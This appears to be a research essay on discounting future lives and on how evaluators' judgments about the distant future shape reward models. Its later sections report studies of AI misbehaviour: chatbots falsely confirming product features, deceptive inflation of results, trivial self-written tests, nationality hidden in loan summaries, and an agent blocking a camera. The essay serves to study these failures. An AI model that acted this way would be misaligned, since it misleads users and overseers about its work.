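Most philosophers who have written about pure time preference between generations think it is a mistake. Lloyd, who disagrees with them, lists 25 works on the other side, from Henry Sidgwick in 1907 to Toby Ord in 2020. Applied to programmes A and B, their argument goes roughly like this:

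1. A government should give one person's life more weight than another's only if the two people differ in some way that matters morally.
2. When a person lives doesn't matter morally.
3. The people whom A and B would save differ only in when they live.
4. So the government should give each life the same weight, and B is better because it saves more of them.

The political philosopher Simon Caney defends the second premise by arguing that being needier or more deserving can justify extra help, but race, gender and class can't, and that date of birth is just as arbitrary as those. Gregory Kavka argued similarly that if living 5,000 miles away doesn't make someone less worthy of help, it is hard to see why living 100 years away should.

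Both utilitarians and non-utilitarians have rejected pure time preference, which gives people's welfare less weight just because it comes later. Sidgwick, a utilitarian, thought that the date of a person's happiness couldn't affect its value from a universal point of view. John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic, also rejected pure time preference, and so does Caney.

Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen added an argument from consequences, which Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, recounts. They ask how you would feel on learning, at 21, that you were about to die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a discount rate of just 1% a year, one person in Cleopatra's time would count for roughly 800 million people today. At 5%, one death next year would outweigh hundreds of millions of deaths in 400 years. (Cowen and Parfit put the figure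 above a billion, which takes closer to 420 years.)

These examples are hard to accept, but they count only against a constant discount rate applied for centuries. The Cleopatra example doesn't apply to someone who gives everyone from 2126 onward half the weight of people today, because that weight never shrinks further.

### Is it a failure of imagination?

If discounting is a mistake, something should explain why so many people make it. The economist Arthur Pigou thought that people see their own future pleasures as if through a faulty telescope, so the pleasures look smaller than they are. Frank Ramsey, who devised the standard economic model of saving for the future, blamed "weakness of the imagination" and called pure time preference "ethically indefensible".

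Lloyd cites experiments that support Pigou's view about people's own futures. People imagine a pleasure or pain as milder if it will happen later, and they picture their future selves somewhat as they picture other people. But Lloyd doubts that this explains how people treat strangers. He argues that 5,000 strangers today are no easier to picture than 6,000 strangers in 70 years, particularly if you stipulate that society will hardly change by then.

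The experiment by Coleman and DeSteno counts against him, because people felt less distress about a stranger's illness when the story was set in the future. But they expected the stranger to suffer about as much either way and just cared less, which isn't quite the error Pigou described. To call that a mistake, one would have to show that people ought to care equally, which takes us back to the argument from impartiality.

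There is also a reason to treat impatience about one's own life more leniently. Some utilitarians count the satisfaction of any preference as good. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) points out that, on this view, a wish to have something sooner deserves some weight even if it is irrational, much like a wish for the Knicks to win. The reasoning doesn't extend to later generations, because the person with the preference isn't the one who loses by it. A model that advises someone on their own savings may have good reason to respect their impatience, but people living in 2126 will not have agreed to be given less weight.

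### Can nearness in time create a duty?

Lloyd's case for discounting begins with a person who must spend the rest of her life in a military bunker that houses two missiles. One will fire in five days and kill all 5,000 people in a town. The other will fire in 70 years and kill all 6,000 people in another town. She can disarm only one. Many people Lloyd has talked to about this say she should disarm the first. Anyone with a discount rate above about 0.26% a year (ln 1.2 / 70) would agree, so even very mild discounting is enough to produce this answer.

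The reaction could also reflect doubt about whether the second missile will kill anyone. A lot can happen in 70 years, and if there is a one-in-six chance that somebody evacuates the second town or disarms its missile, the two choices save the same number of people on average. Lloyd gathered these reactions in conversation, which is a reasonable way to find an intuition worth explaining, but not to measure how common it is or establish what causes it.

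His most useful point for anyone collecting judgments is that "which outcome is worse?" and "what must she do?" are separate questions. Most people think a father should save his own daughter from drowning even if he could save two strangers instead. He can agree that two deaths are worse than one and still be right to save her. Similarly, someone can believe that 6,000 deaths 70 years from now are worse than 5,000 this week and that the person in the bunker must prevent the 5,000.

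On this basis, Lloyd reinterprets Frederick's survey, which critics of discounting often cite. The 64% who called a death next year and a death in a century equally bad had compared two outcomes without saying whom a government should save first. The 80% who spread the lives saved across three generations may have felt that fairness mattered more than nearness in that case, while still giving nearness some weight.

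This reading is possible, but we don't know whether ordinary respondents distinguish between how bad a death is and which programme to fund. If they do, an evaluator can consistently call the two deaths equally bad and fund programme A, and the difference between her answers isn't a framing effect. A developer who pooled answers to both kinds of question would then be treating two of the evaluator's beliefs as one.

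Lloyd argues that nearness in time strengthens a duty because people close together in time can influence many of the same events. The person in the bunker can influence only events from now on. Someone in the first town in five days' time will be able to influence almost all of those events, but someone in the second town in 70 years' time can do nothing about the 70 years in between. Lloyd argues that having responsibilities for the same stretch of history is a relationship, a little like friendship or shared nationality, and that it creates a special obligation. Distance in space makes no such difference, because by his geometry two people in danger at the same moment share equally much of that history with the person choosing between them, wherever they are. This is his answer to Kavka.

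In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek also appeal to overlapping moral concern, along with equality and special duties, to argue that concern for future well-being should decline over time.

A critic might doubt that strangers who will never meet owe each other more just because they could influence the same events. Lloyd concedes that a full answer would need a general theory of which relationships create obligations, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. He also has no definition of how much two people's futures overlap if the future has no end. Since the relationship holds only between beings that can have duties, it gives no reason to save an animal sooner rather than later, and presumably no reason to save a newborn baby sooner either.

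Under exponential discounting, there is always some date so distant that saving one person today beats saving a billion people then. Lloyd agrees with his opponents that this is absurd, so he thinks the weight of a future life must level off above zero. His reason is that everyone has a general duty to strangers, and special obligations add to it.

This makes choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a life counts for 1 today and for 0.2 at any distance of a century or more. Programme A saves 100 lives today and ranks higher than programme B, whose 200 later lives count as 40. If both programmes start a century later, every life counts for 0.2, and B ranks higher by 40 to 20. When A's date arrives, its lives count for 1 again, and A ranks higher by 100 to 40.

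Lloyd thinks this is acceptable because our obligations change when our relationships do. A man might rightly promise his charity's money to the museum that shows his wife's archaeological finds, even if he knows that he will one day be widowed, marry a cancer researcher and owe more to her work. If Lloyd is right, an evaluator who fails a time-consistency test may be reporting a value accurately.

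### Discounting for kinship

*The only ethical argument for positive δ* (Mogensen, 2022) defends discounting for pure time preference (δ) without claiming that time matters in itself. Mogensen disputes the first premise of the impartiality argument. He says he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. His reason for favouring her applies to him and not to everybody. So a person may be right to favour some people over others even when they are all equal in every way that matters.

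Under common morality, people may favour close relatives over distant ones. The next generation includes our children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that includes our grandchildren. Later descendants are more distantly related to us, so we may give them less extra weight, and their date of birth is a rough guide to how much less.

Parfit had two objections to giving distant people less weight. The first was that special relationships make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that they plainly do, since most people think it is worse to steer a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. Parfit's second objection was that we shouldn't count our descendants for less than complete strangers, so the discounting has to stop somewhere. Mogensen agrees, and therefore rejects the standard practice of using one discount rate forever. A constant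 rate of 1.5% a year would give people 500 years from now 1/1,710 of our weight. To justify that, we would have to value one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which strikes him as too partial. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

That limit allows large differences in weight. The median American in the survey by Cropper and colleagues gave people a century away 1/44 of the weight of people today, which is well within the limit. The Swedish estimate of about 1/3,000 is outside it.

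The bigger difficulty is that programmes A and B both save strangers. An evaluator in Ohio is no more closely related to a stranger today than to one in 2126, so kinship gives her no reason to choose A. Mogensen sees the same problem when rich countries decide whether to help poor countries now or protect them from climate change later, since both groups are mostly unrelated to people in the rich countries.

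His solution is to ask what everyone alive today has reason to do together. Suppose two mothers can rescue exactly two of three drowning people, but only by cooperating. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither mother has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, the whole living population might have reason to favour the next generation, since its members will all be children of people alive today.

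The example of the two mothers is hard to extend to humanity, because eight billion people can't agree on what to do as easily as two can. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity is the kind of group that can have reasons, and how a parent's reason could become a reason for a group that isn't anyone's parent.

Even if all of this works, it may only permit giving distant people less weight. Mogensen thinks that people must favour closer relatives to some degree but may favour them much more than they must. Within that range, an evaluator who picks A and one who picks B have both chosen acceptably, and neither choice is a judgment about which programme is better. A reward model would still convert their choices into scores as if they were such judgments.

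### Time or social distance?

People may favour the present only because people in 2126 are strangers to them, and people usually give less to strangers. Researchers measure this "social discounting" by having participants imagine the 100 people closest to them, in order of closeness, and choose between, say, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given rank.

Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, measured how much 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries discounted by social distance and by time. Students who discounted less on either measure tended to show more concern for future generations, though social discounting was the better predictor. But a correlation among students can't show that feeling distant from future people makes anyone discount them.

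Greene argues that people aren't biased about time at all when they judge the lives of later generations. In experiments, the preference for having good things sooner shrinks or disappears when people choose for somebody else. Greene thinks this preference is a dislike of waiting. You might take one cookie now over two in ten hours, but probably not if you would be unconscious for those ten hours and feel only seconds pass. A dislike of waiting gives people no reason to discount what happens in 2126, because nobody alive today will be waiting then. Greene suggests that Cleopatra wouldn't have cared whether her dessert killed someone in 1522 or in 2022, though she might have cared whether the victim was a commoner or a queen.

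Social distance would explain why discount rates fall with delay, since someone born in 200 years is hardly more of a stranger than someone born in 100, but it fits other evidence badly. The American respondents gave a life saved 100 years from now a quarter of the weight of one saved in 50 years, though nearly everyone saved would be a stranger at either date. Chapman also found similar discount rates for close and distant beneficiaries. Doubt about whether the programmes would work could account for some of these results, but social distance doesn't seem to fully explain the discounting.

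A developer could separate discounting for time from discounting for social distance by changing who benefits. Suppose programme A saves 100 people now in a country the evaluator has never visited, and programme B saves 200 people in her home town in a century. Someone who discounts for time should stay with A, while someone who discounts for social distance has a reason to switch to B.

Greene considers social bias easier to defend than time bias, because relationships matter to people and dates are arbitrary. This is true of love for one's family, but much less obviously true of a preference for queens over commoners, or for people who share one's nationality or way of life. Caney's comparison with race and class applies fully to those preferences. A developer who found that evaluators discount for social distance would know what to ask about next, but not whether to correct the discount.

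### What does the public accept?

If philosophers can't settle the question, a developer might look for principles that most people endorse. Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, asked 3,619 people in seven countries, including Japan, France, India and South Africa, to rate 12 principles from 0 to 6. All 12 scored well above the midpoint. Keeping nature and society clean for future people scored highest (5.21), followed by not harming them (5.10). Making sure that they are as well off as we are scored lowest (4.71).

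The 12 principles did not include one saying that people alive today should come first, so nobody could endorse discounting. SoGive's survey gave its British respondents that option, and they tended to agree with both discounting and the opposing view.

Agreement also weakened when the principles were used to justify higher taxes. Hiromitsu and colleagues described a government that wanted to raise taxes to fight climate change and asked which principles would be persuasive reasons for it. People could pick as many as they liked, but only 37% picked even the most popular one. About 9% found none persuasive, and 18% of this group mentioned tax when explaining their answer, compared with 3% of the others. Many of those who found none persuasive had rated the principles highly earlier in the survey.

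The high score for avoiding harm suggests a limit on what programmes A and B can teach a model. Both programmes rescue people from a danger the government didn't create, whereas a leaking waste repository would be a harm we inflict. Parfit thought nobody should give harms of that kind less weight because the victims aren't kin, while some people Lloyd has spoken to would discount them more steeply than failures to help. Whoever is right, a model shouldn't take a discount rate from questions about rescue and apply it to questions about nuclear waste.

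### Do the experts agree?

Economists need a discount rate to decide whether a sea wall or a carbon tax is worth its cost, so they have argued about this for decades. Many start from a formula named after Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in what people consume, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The growth rate is a forecast, and δ is mostly a value judgment. Some economists choose η on ethical grounds, while others estimate it from behaviour.

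In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists who had published on discounting for their view of each part of the discount rate. They used 197 responses, 185 of which included numbers. The recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, and more than three-quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable.

They agreed much less about pure time preference. Nobody asked them about programmes A and B, but their answers imply very different verdicts.

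| Economists' answers on pure time preference | Rate per year | Programme B, in present lives |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0% | 200 |
| Median | 0.5% | 121 |
| Mean | 1.1% | 67 |
| Highest | 8% | 0.07 |

At least half of these economists gave a rate low enough to favour B, but a developer who averaged their rates would train the model to favour A.

The spreads that Drupp and colleagues report suggest that most of the disagreement over the discount rate comes from values rather than facts, provided that η counts as a value. In the formula, typical differences over δ move the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, and so do typical differences over η. Typical differences over growth move it by about 1.2. If the three vary independently, δ and η together account for about three-quarters of the variance.

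The economists' recommendations don't follow the formula closely, however. The formula would give an average rate of 3.5%, but they recommended 2.3% on average. An economist whose δ was one point higher recommended a rate only about a third of a point higher. Much depended on whether they thought ethics or forecasts of market returns should determine the rate. Someone who relied entirely on market returns would recommend a rate about two points higher than someone who relied entirely on ethics. Better forecasts won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether today's investors should have any say in what we owe to people in 2126.

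Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers who work on discounting and found strong support for the same 2%. Only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. As the study's title suggests, people who support the same number disagree about the ethics. One participant thought it acceptable, and sometimes obligatory, to give more weight to people nearer and dearer to us, which is close to Mogensen's position and far from Caney's.

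Two experts can agree on a 2% discount rate but disagree about how much future lives count. Suppose both expect growth of 2% a year. One has no pure time preference and sets η at 1. The other has a pure time preference of 1% and sets η at 0.5. They would approve the same sea walls, but the first values programme B at 200 present lives and chooses it, while the second values it at 74 and chooses A.

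Applying the agreed 2% directly to lives would be even worse. It would value B at 27 present lives, partly on the grounds that people in 2126 will be richer, but being richer doesn't make dying less bad.

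## Can evaluators foresee distant outcomes well enough to judge them?

An evaluator who has settled every ethical question about discounting can still choose the worse programme if her forecast is wrong. Suppose she gives all lives equal weight and compares programme A, which saves 100 lives now, with programme B, which will save 200 lives in a century if it lasts that long. She thinks B has a 90% chance of lasting, so she expects it to save 180 lives and chooses it. If the real chance is 37%, B can be expected to save only 74, and a reward model trained on her choice will score the worse programme higher.

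Her choice is foresight feedback, which people give before they know the consequences, so it rests on a prediction. People give hindsight feedback after seeing real or simulated consequences. The difference matters even when the consequences arrive within minutes.

### Buying a television with and without hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of feedback on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the user needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of prices and features for three products, but the user could learn the features only by asking. The user's score, which the researchers called true utility, was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product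 divided by the price the user paid.

They define the value of a conversation in two ways:

foresight value = sum of (evaluator's probability for each outcome × its utility)

hindsight value = sum of (simulator's probability for each outcome × its utility)

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the evaluator believes. Suppose the user wants 8K resolution, and buying a television scores 0.8 if it has the feature and −1 if it doesn't. If the user thinks there is a 30% chance that this television has it, the foresight value of buying is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.46. If the chatbot falsely confirms the resolution and the user's confidence rises to 90%, the foresight value rises to 0.62. The hindsight value is −1 either way, because the simulator isn't given the conversation and its output still shows that the television lacks the feature.

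Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preference pairs for each of the three tasks, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. A large language model acted as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. As chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. In the shopping task, true utility fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. The chatbots learned to exaggerate good features and claim ones that didn't exist. When the simulated evaluators saw the outcome before rating, satisfaction and true utility both rose.

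The team then tested the trained shopping chatbots with 200 people. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and another after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Training feedback | First rating (out of 5) | Rating with hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

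The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was misleading its users. The participants' values can't explain the gap, because the researchers had told them which feature they needed. The gap came from their forecasts, which relied on information the chatbot had supplied.

### What can a simulated century supply?

Evaluators can't wait a century to see how a policy turns out, but a developer could show them a simulated account of that century. This would help separate their values from their forecasts, because anyone who chose one policy only because they feared a later government would abandon the alternative should switch after reading an account in which the alternative survived.

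But the account would have to be accurate, and nobody could check it, whereas in the shopping task a table showed whether the television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is useful, because its errors don't depend on the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people. That protects the feedback from manipulation but not from the simulator's errors. If the simulator gives B a 90% chance of lasting when the real chance is 37%, all the evaluators will see B succeed too often. Their judgments may then agree closely, and collecting more of them won't reveal the mistake.

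Simulations of people already have trouble over much shorter periods. *Long-term Measurements* reviews studies in which language models play chatbot users over several sessions. It warns that the scenarios become unrealistic as the horizon grows, and that a simulation can't reveal risks that are missing from the simulator's training data. Both problems would presumably be worse over a century. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture cause and effect in processes with many stages.

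Evaluators who only mark which simulated outcome is better also can't convey how bad a rare disaster would be. Suppose a cheap waste repository has a 1% chance of poisoning a city within a century and an expensive one has none. The cheap one turns out better in 99 of 100 simulated centuries, because it cost less and nothing leaked. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it scores about 4.6 points higher (ln 99), whether the leak would kill ten people or a million. For the size of the disaster to count, evaluators would have to rate how good each outcome is or compare each repository's full range of possible outcomes.

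Even an accurate simulation has to be written in some particular way, and Coleman and DeSteno's work on vividness suggests that a detailed account of life in 2126 could change the values it was meant to bring out.

### Judging what the evaluator can't see

Evaluators often judge an AI system without seeing everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF learns in that case. In the paper's model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from some observations and prefers whichever course of action then seems better, so training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

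Two kinds of bad behaviour can follow. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it is, for example by hiding the error messages from a failed software installation. In overjustification, it does worse work to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They proved that, under their assumptions, any system that RLHF favours must show at least one of these faults if it isn't the best one.

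When evaluators miss part of what has already happened, a model has an incentive to make its work look better than it is. The incentive should be similar when they judge outcomes in 2126, which nobody can see yet. A model that advises on waste storage could earn better ratings by leaving out doubts about groundwater. It could also recommend monitoring stations, which look reassuring, when spending the same money on deeper burial would protect more people.

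A possible remedy is to interpret each judgment in light of what the evaluator believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that evaluators thought had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knows about the mistake can still infer from the positive feedback that evaluators like grasping. Similarly, if an evaluator chooses B thinking it has a 90% chance of lasting, her choice is evidence about how she values 180 expected lives, not 73.

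Inferring evaluators' values from their judgments requires knowing what they believe, or at least having a model flexible enough to cover their beliefs, and sometimes even that isn't enough. Suppose evaluators always assume that a buried repository has a 10% chance of leaking, and their judgments put the overall value of burial at −10. They might value a safe repository at 0 and a leak at −100, but −5 and −55 fit equally well. At a site where the real chance of a leak is 50%, burial is worth −50 on the first set of values and −30 on the second. If storage above ground is worth −40, burial is the worse option on the first set and the better option on the second. Lang and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons. In this example, asking evaluators about a safe repository and a leaking one separately would resolve it.

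### Leaving the long term to an overseer

Liang and colleagues show evaluators the outcome, while *MONA* keeps outcomes out of the feedback. Its agent learns from one step at a time, so any foresight has to come from the overseer's estimate of each step's future value. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with later rewards, so it can discover long plans that no human understands.

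The researchers tested this in three small environments where cheating required more than one step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

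In the second environment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. By design, nationality perfectly predicted which decision would earn a reward. The ordinary agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this, and it made roughly the best decisions possible without knowing nationality. In the third environment, a simple grid world, an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block it when trained over a long enough horizon, but the MONA agent did not.

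The overseer's estimates didn't have to be perfect. Adding random noise to them in the grid world made the agent less reliable, but letting the agent plan a few steps ahead could restore good performance without the cheating. Random noise is a mild test, though, because an overseer who consistently overestimates how long institutions last would push every step in the same wrong direction.

In another version of the loan experiment, the team replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model decided the loan. The hidden references to nationality came back. The researchers therefore argue against the kind of hindsight feedback Liang and colleagues use, at least for future systems much more capable than people. They would rather have overseers judge whether a plan seems good, and they would address flattery and similar faults in other ways.

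Real outcomes from 2126 aren't available, so the only dispute is whether to use simulated ones. *MONA* makes a system less likely to pursue a century-long plan that its overseers don't understand, but it doesn't improve the overseers' forecasts. It also gives little protection when people rate advice, which is how judgments about the distant future most often enter training. A system answers a question about nuclear waste in a single step, and MONA doesn't stop it from earning approval with an answer that is persuasive but wrong.

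### How long can developers wait for real outcomes?

Several proposals from 2026 would replace some predictions with real experience. In the browser study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, the second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first, which was long enough to expose some mistakes. One participant had confidently told coworkers about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

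*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking users again after days or weeks. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models and, if the answers proved valid, to train them. As the delay grows, fewer users answer and it becomes harder to tell which part of a conversation caused the result. One of the paper's suggestions is to train a second model to predict a conversation's eventual result, so that it can supply a reward immediately. But that model would need examples of conversations whose eventual results are known, and no chatbot conversation has a known result after even ten years.

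Controlled studies of chatbot use are also short. The examples in *Long-term Measurements* last three to 12 weeks. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call for feedback over days, months and years, and cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists gradually lost expertise while using AI. They warn that such studies are hard to scale up, and that many things besides the model influence a person's life. A year is also only a hundredth of the time until programme B's outcomes, and a developer may have replaced the model by then.

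Delayed feedback could improve some judgments about the distant future, because some long-term plans show early signs of success or failure. After five years, an inspector can check whether the seals on a waste repository are corroding faster than expected, but not whether people in 2126 will remember where the waste is.

### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Much of the debate about long-range forecasting relies on anecdotes. Optimists list old predictions that look prescient and sceptics list ones that failed badly, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes. A proper experiment would take at least ten years.

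*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists had estimated the chances of events such as countries acquiring nuclear weapons or borders changing within five, ten and 25 years. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting well.

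The forecasters did well. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports their accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). For nuclear weapons, this is the probability that a forecaster rated a country that later acquired them as more likely to do so than a country that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast. On borders, which were harder to forecast, even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86, and specialists did no better than generalists.

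So some forecasters can foresee some things 25 years ahead. But *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that these forecasters may have been unusually gifted and their questions fairly easy. Most countries never try to build a nuclear weapon, and it takes little insight to see that Luxembourg is less likely to try than Iran.

AUC also measures only whether forecasters put countries in the right order. A forecaster who gave 60% to every country that acquired the weapons and 40% to every country that didn't would score a perfect 1, even if 40% was far too high for most of them. An evaluator choosing between A and B needs the probability itself, because B is better if its chance of lasting a century is above 50% and worse if it is below. Knowing that B is more likely to last than some other programme doesn't show whether its chance is above 50%.

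Some parts of a forecast can be reliable over very long periods. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so physicists know that 99.7% of any buried today will not have decayed by 2126, but they don't know whether anyone will dig it up. Evaluators could leave the physics to experts, but no experts have a comparable record of predicting governments or technology a century ahead.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast further ahead in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had an incentive to be accurate and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

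Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the other group, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and the tournament's two groups of forecasters did about equally well overall. One hope was that short-term results like these would show whom to trust about the long term, but they give a developer no reason to prefer either group's view of the next century. Even if one group had clearly won over three years, it might not have been the better guide to 2100, since predicting next year's events may take different skills from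 predicting how a technology will change the world.

### Can forecasters check each other?

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people once the outcome is known. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Waiting for the outcome works badly for a question about 2126, because forecasters have little reason to try hard for a prize that arrives after their death.

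Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and three colleagues proposed in 2021, scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, who do the same in return. If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best strategy is to work out the truth yourself. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions.

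Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another group's median can motivate careful work, but it rewards agreement whether or not the agreed answer is right. Suppose the real chance of some disaster is 10%, but both groups have read the same famous estimate of 1%. If everyone answers 1%, everyone gets a perfect score. In another case, a forecaster has good evidence that the chance is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. If she is right about the median, her squared penalty is (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0324 for answering honestly and zero for answering 2%. Unless she can get her evidence to the other group, she can expect a better score by ignoring it.

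Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's judgments, can be tested on questions that resolve within a year or two. Good results would be encouraging, but they would show only that skilled forecasters' shared expectations are accurate where experience could have corrected them. Nobody has had that kind of correction on questions about the next century. If developers used reciprocal scoring to pay evaluators for judgments about 2126, the data would be more consistent but might contain the same errors.

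### Does anyone know what an action will lead to?

Some philosophers think the problem is more basic than inaccurate forecasts. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea what the overall consequences of our actions will be. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman and cannot know that Hitler will be among her descendants. Ordinary actions have similar effects, because delaying someone by a few minutes can change which child they conceive, and that child will affect other people's lives.

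The 100 people whom Programme A saves may have children and grandchildren by 2126, and some of them might cure a disease or start a war. The example excludes these effects by assuming that the people saved by Programmes A and B differ only in when they live.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these unknown effects shouldn't trouble us. Helping someone across the road might cause the birth of a tyrant or prevent one. You have no reason to think either more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out when you estimate the expected result. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can ignore the chance that a person saved by A will have a murderous great-grandchild.

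Greaves thinks a harder problem arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. A permanent nuclear waste repository might make nuclear power more acceptable, which could limit climate change but also spread materials for weapons. These effects don't cancel out just because their sizes are unknown.

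Suppose a repository would save 100 lives over the next few decades compared with storage above ground. One reasonable estimate of its indirect effects by 2126 is 10,000 more lives saved, and another is 10,000 lost. The repository is then either better by 10,100 lives or worse by 9,900, and the 100 lives an evaluator can foresee hardly affect the comparison. Forcing her to choose would train the reward model on a preference she may have no good reason to hold.

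One reply is that most effects fade. If a law has a 5% chance of repeal each year, it lasts 20 years on average and has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. An evaluator could then focus on the law's near-term effects. But this doesn't help with actions whose indirect effects may grow, such as climate change or the spread of weapons.

Another reply, from Greaves and William MacAskill's case for longtermism, is that some states are both foreseeable in the near term and very likely to last. Human extinction is the clearest example. If humanity dies out this century, we can know without further forecasting that there will be no people in the year 3000. An evaluator can therefore judge a policy on preventing extinction by estimating how much it changes the risk over the next few decades, which requires a much shorter forecast. Because extinction is irreversible, there may also be a case for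 preventing it now and leaving other choices to later judges.

This makes the forecast shorter but not necessarily easy. Research on dangerous viruses could produce a vaccine that stops a pandemic or give someone the recipe for starting one, so an evaluator may not even know whether it raises or lowers the risk. The specialists and superforecasters in the tournament also disagreed about the risks themselves. Anyone can foresee that extinction would leave no future people, but how much would be lost depends on how good their lives would have been, which an evaluator cannot check.

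## What would a model learn from inconsistent judgments about the future?

A reward model gives every answer a single score, even when the evaluators disagreed with one another or contradicted themselves. If their judgments about the distant future are inconsistent, training will still run smoothly and the scores will look normal, but they will partly reflect how the questions were asked rather than what the evaluators value.

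### One score from two wordings

Suppose 80% of evaluators prefer a distant benefit to a nearer one under one wording of a question, and 46% prefer it under another. Both percentages come from Frederick's survey, although his two questions differed in more than wording. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the distant benefit's score minus the nearer one's is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the distant benefit. This difference is ln(80/20) = +1.39 for the first wording and ln(46/54) = −0.16 for the second, so which benefit scores higher depends on the wording.

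If a developer pools equal numbers of answers to each wording, 63% favour the distant benefit and the gap is +0.53. A different mix of wordings gives a different gap.

| Share of questions with the first wording | Evaluators choosing the distant benefit | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 90% | 77% | +1.19 |
| 50% | 63% | +0.53 |
| 10% | 49% | −0.02 |
| 0% | 46% | −0.16 |

The distant benefit comes out ahead whenever the first wording supplies more than about 12% of the data.

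Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest gap into a near-certain recommendation. In theory, full training multiplies the language model's original odds of recommending the distant benefit by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is 0.1 and the odds start out even, a gap of +0.53 leads the model to recommend the distant benefit 99.5% of the time. If the developer had used only the second wording, the model would recommend it 17% of the time.

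This assumes that the reward model's input doesn't include the wording, for example because the wording appears only in the evaluators' instructions. If the wording is part of the user's prompt, the reward model can learn a separate gap for each version. The trained model will then reproduce the framing effect by giving people different advice depending on how they phrase the question.

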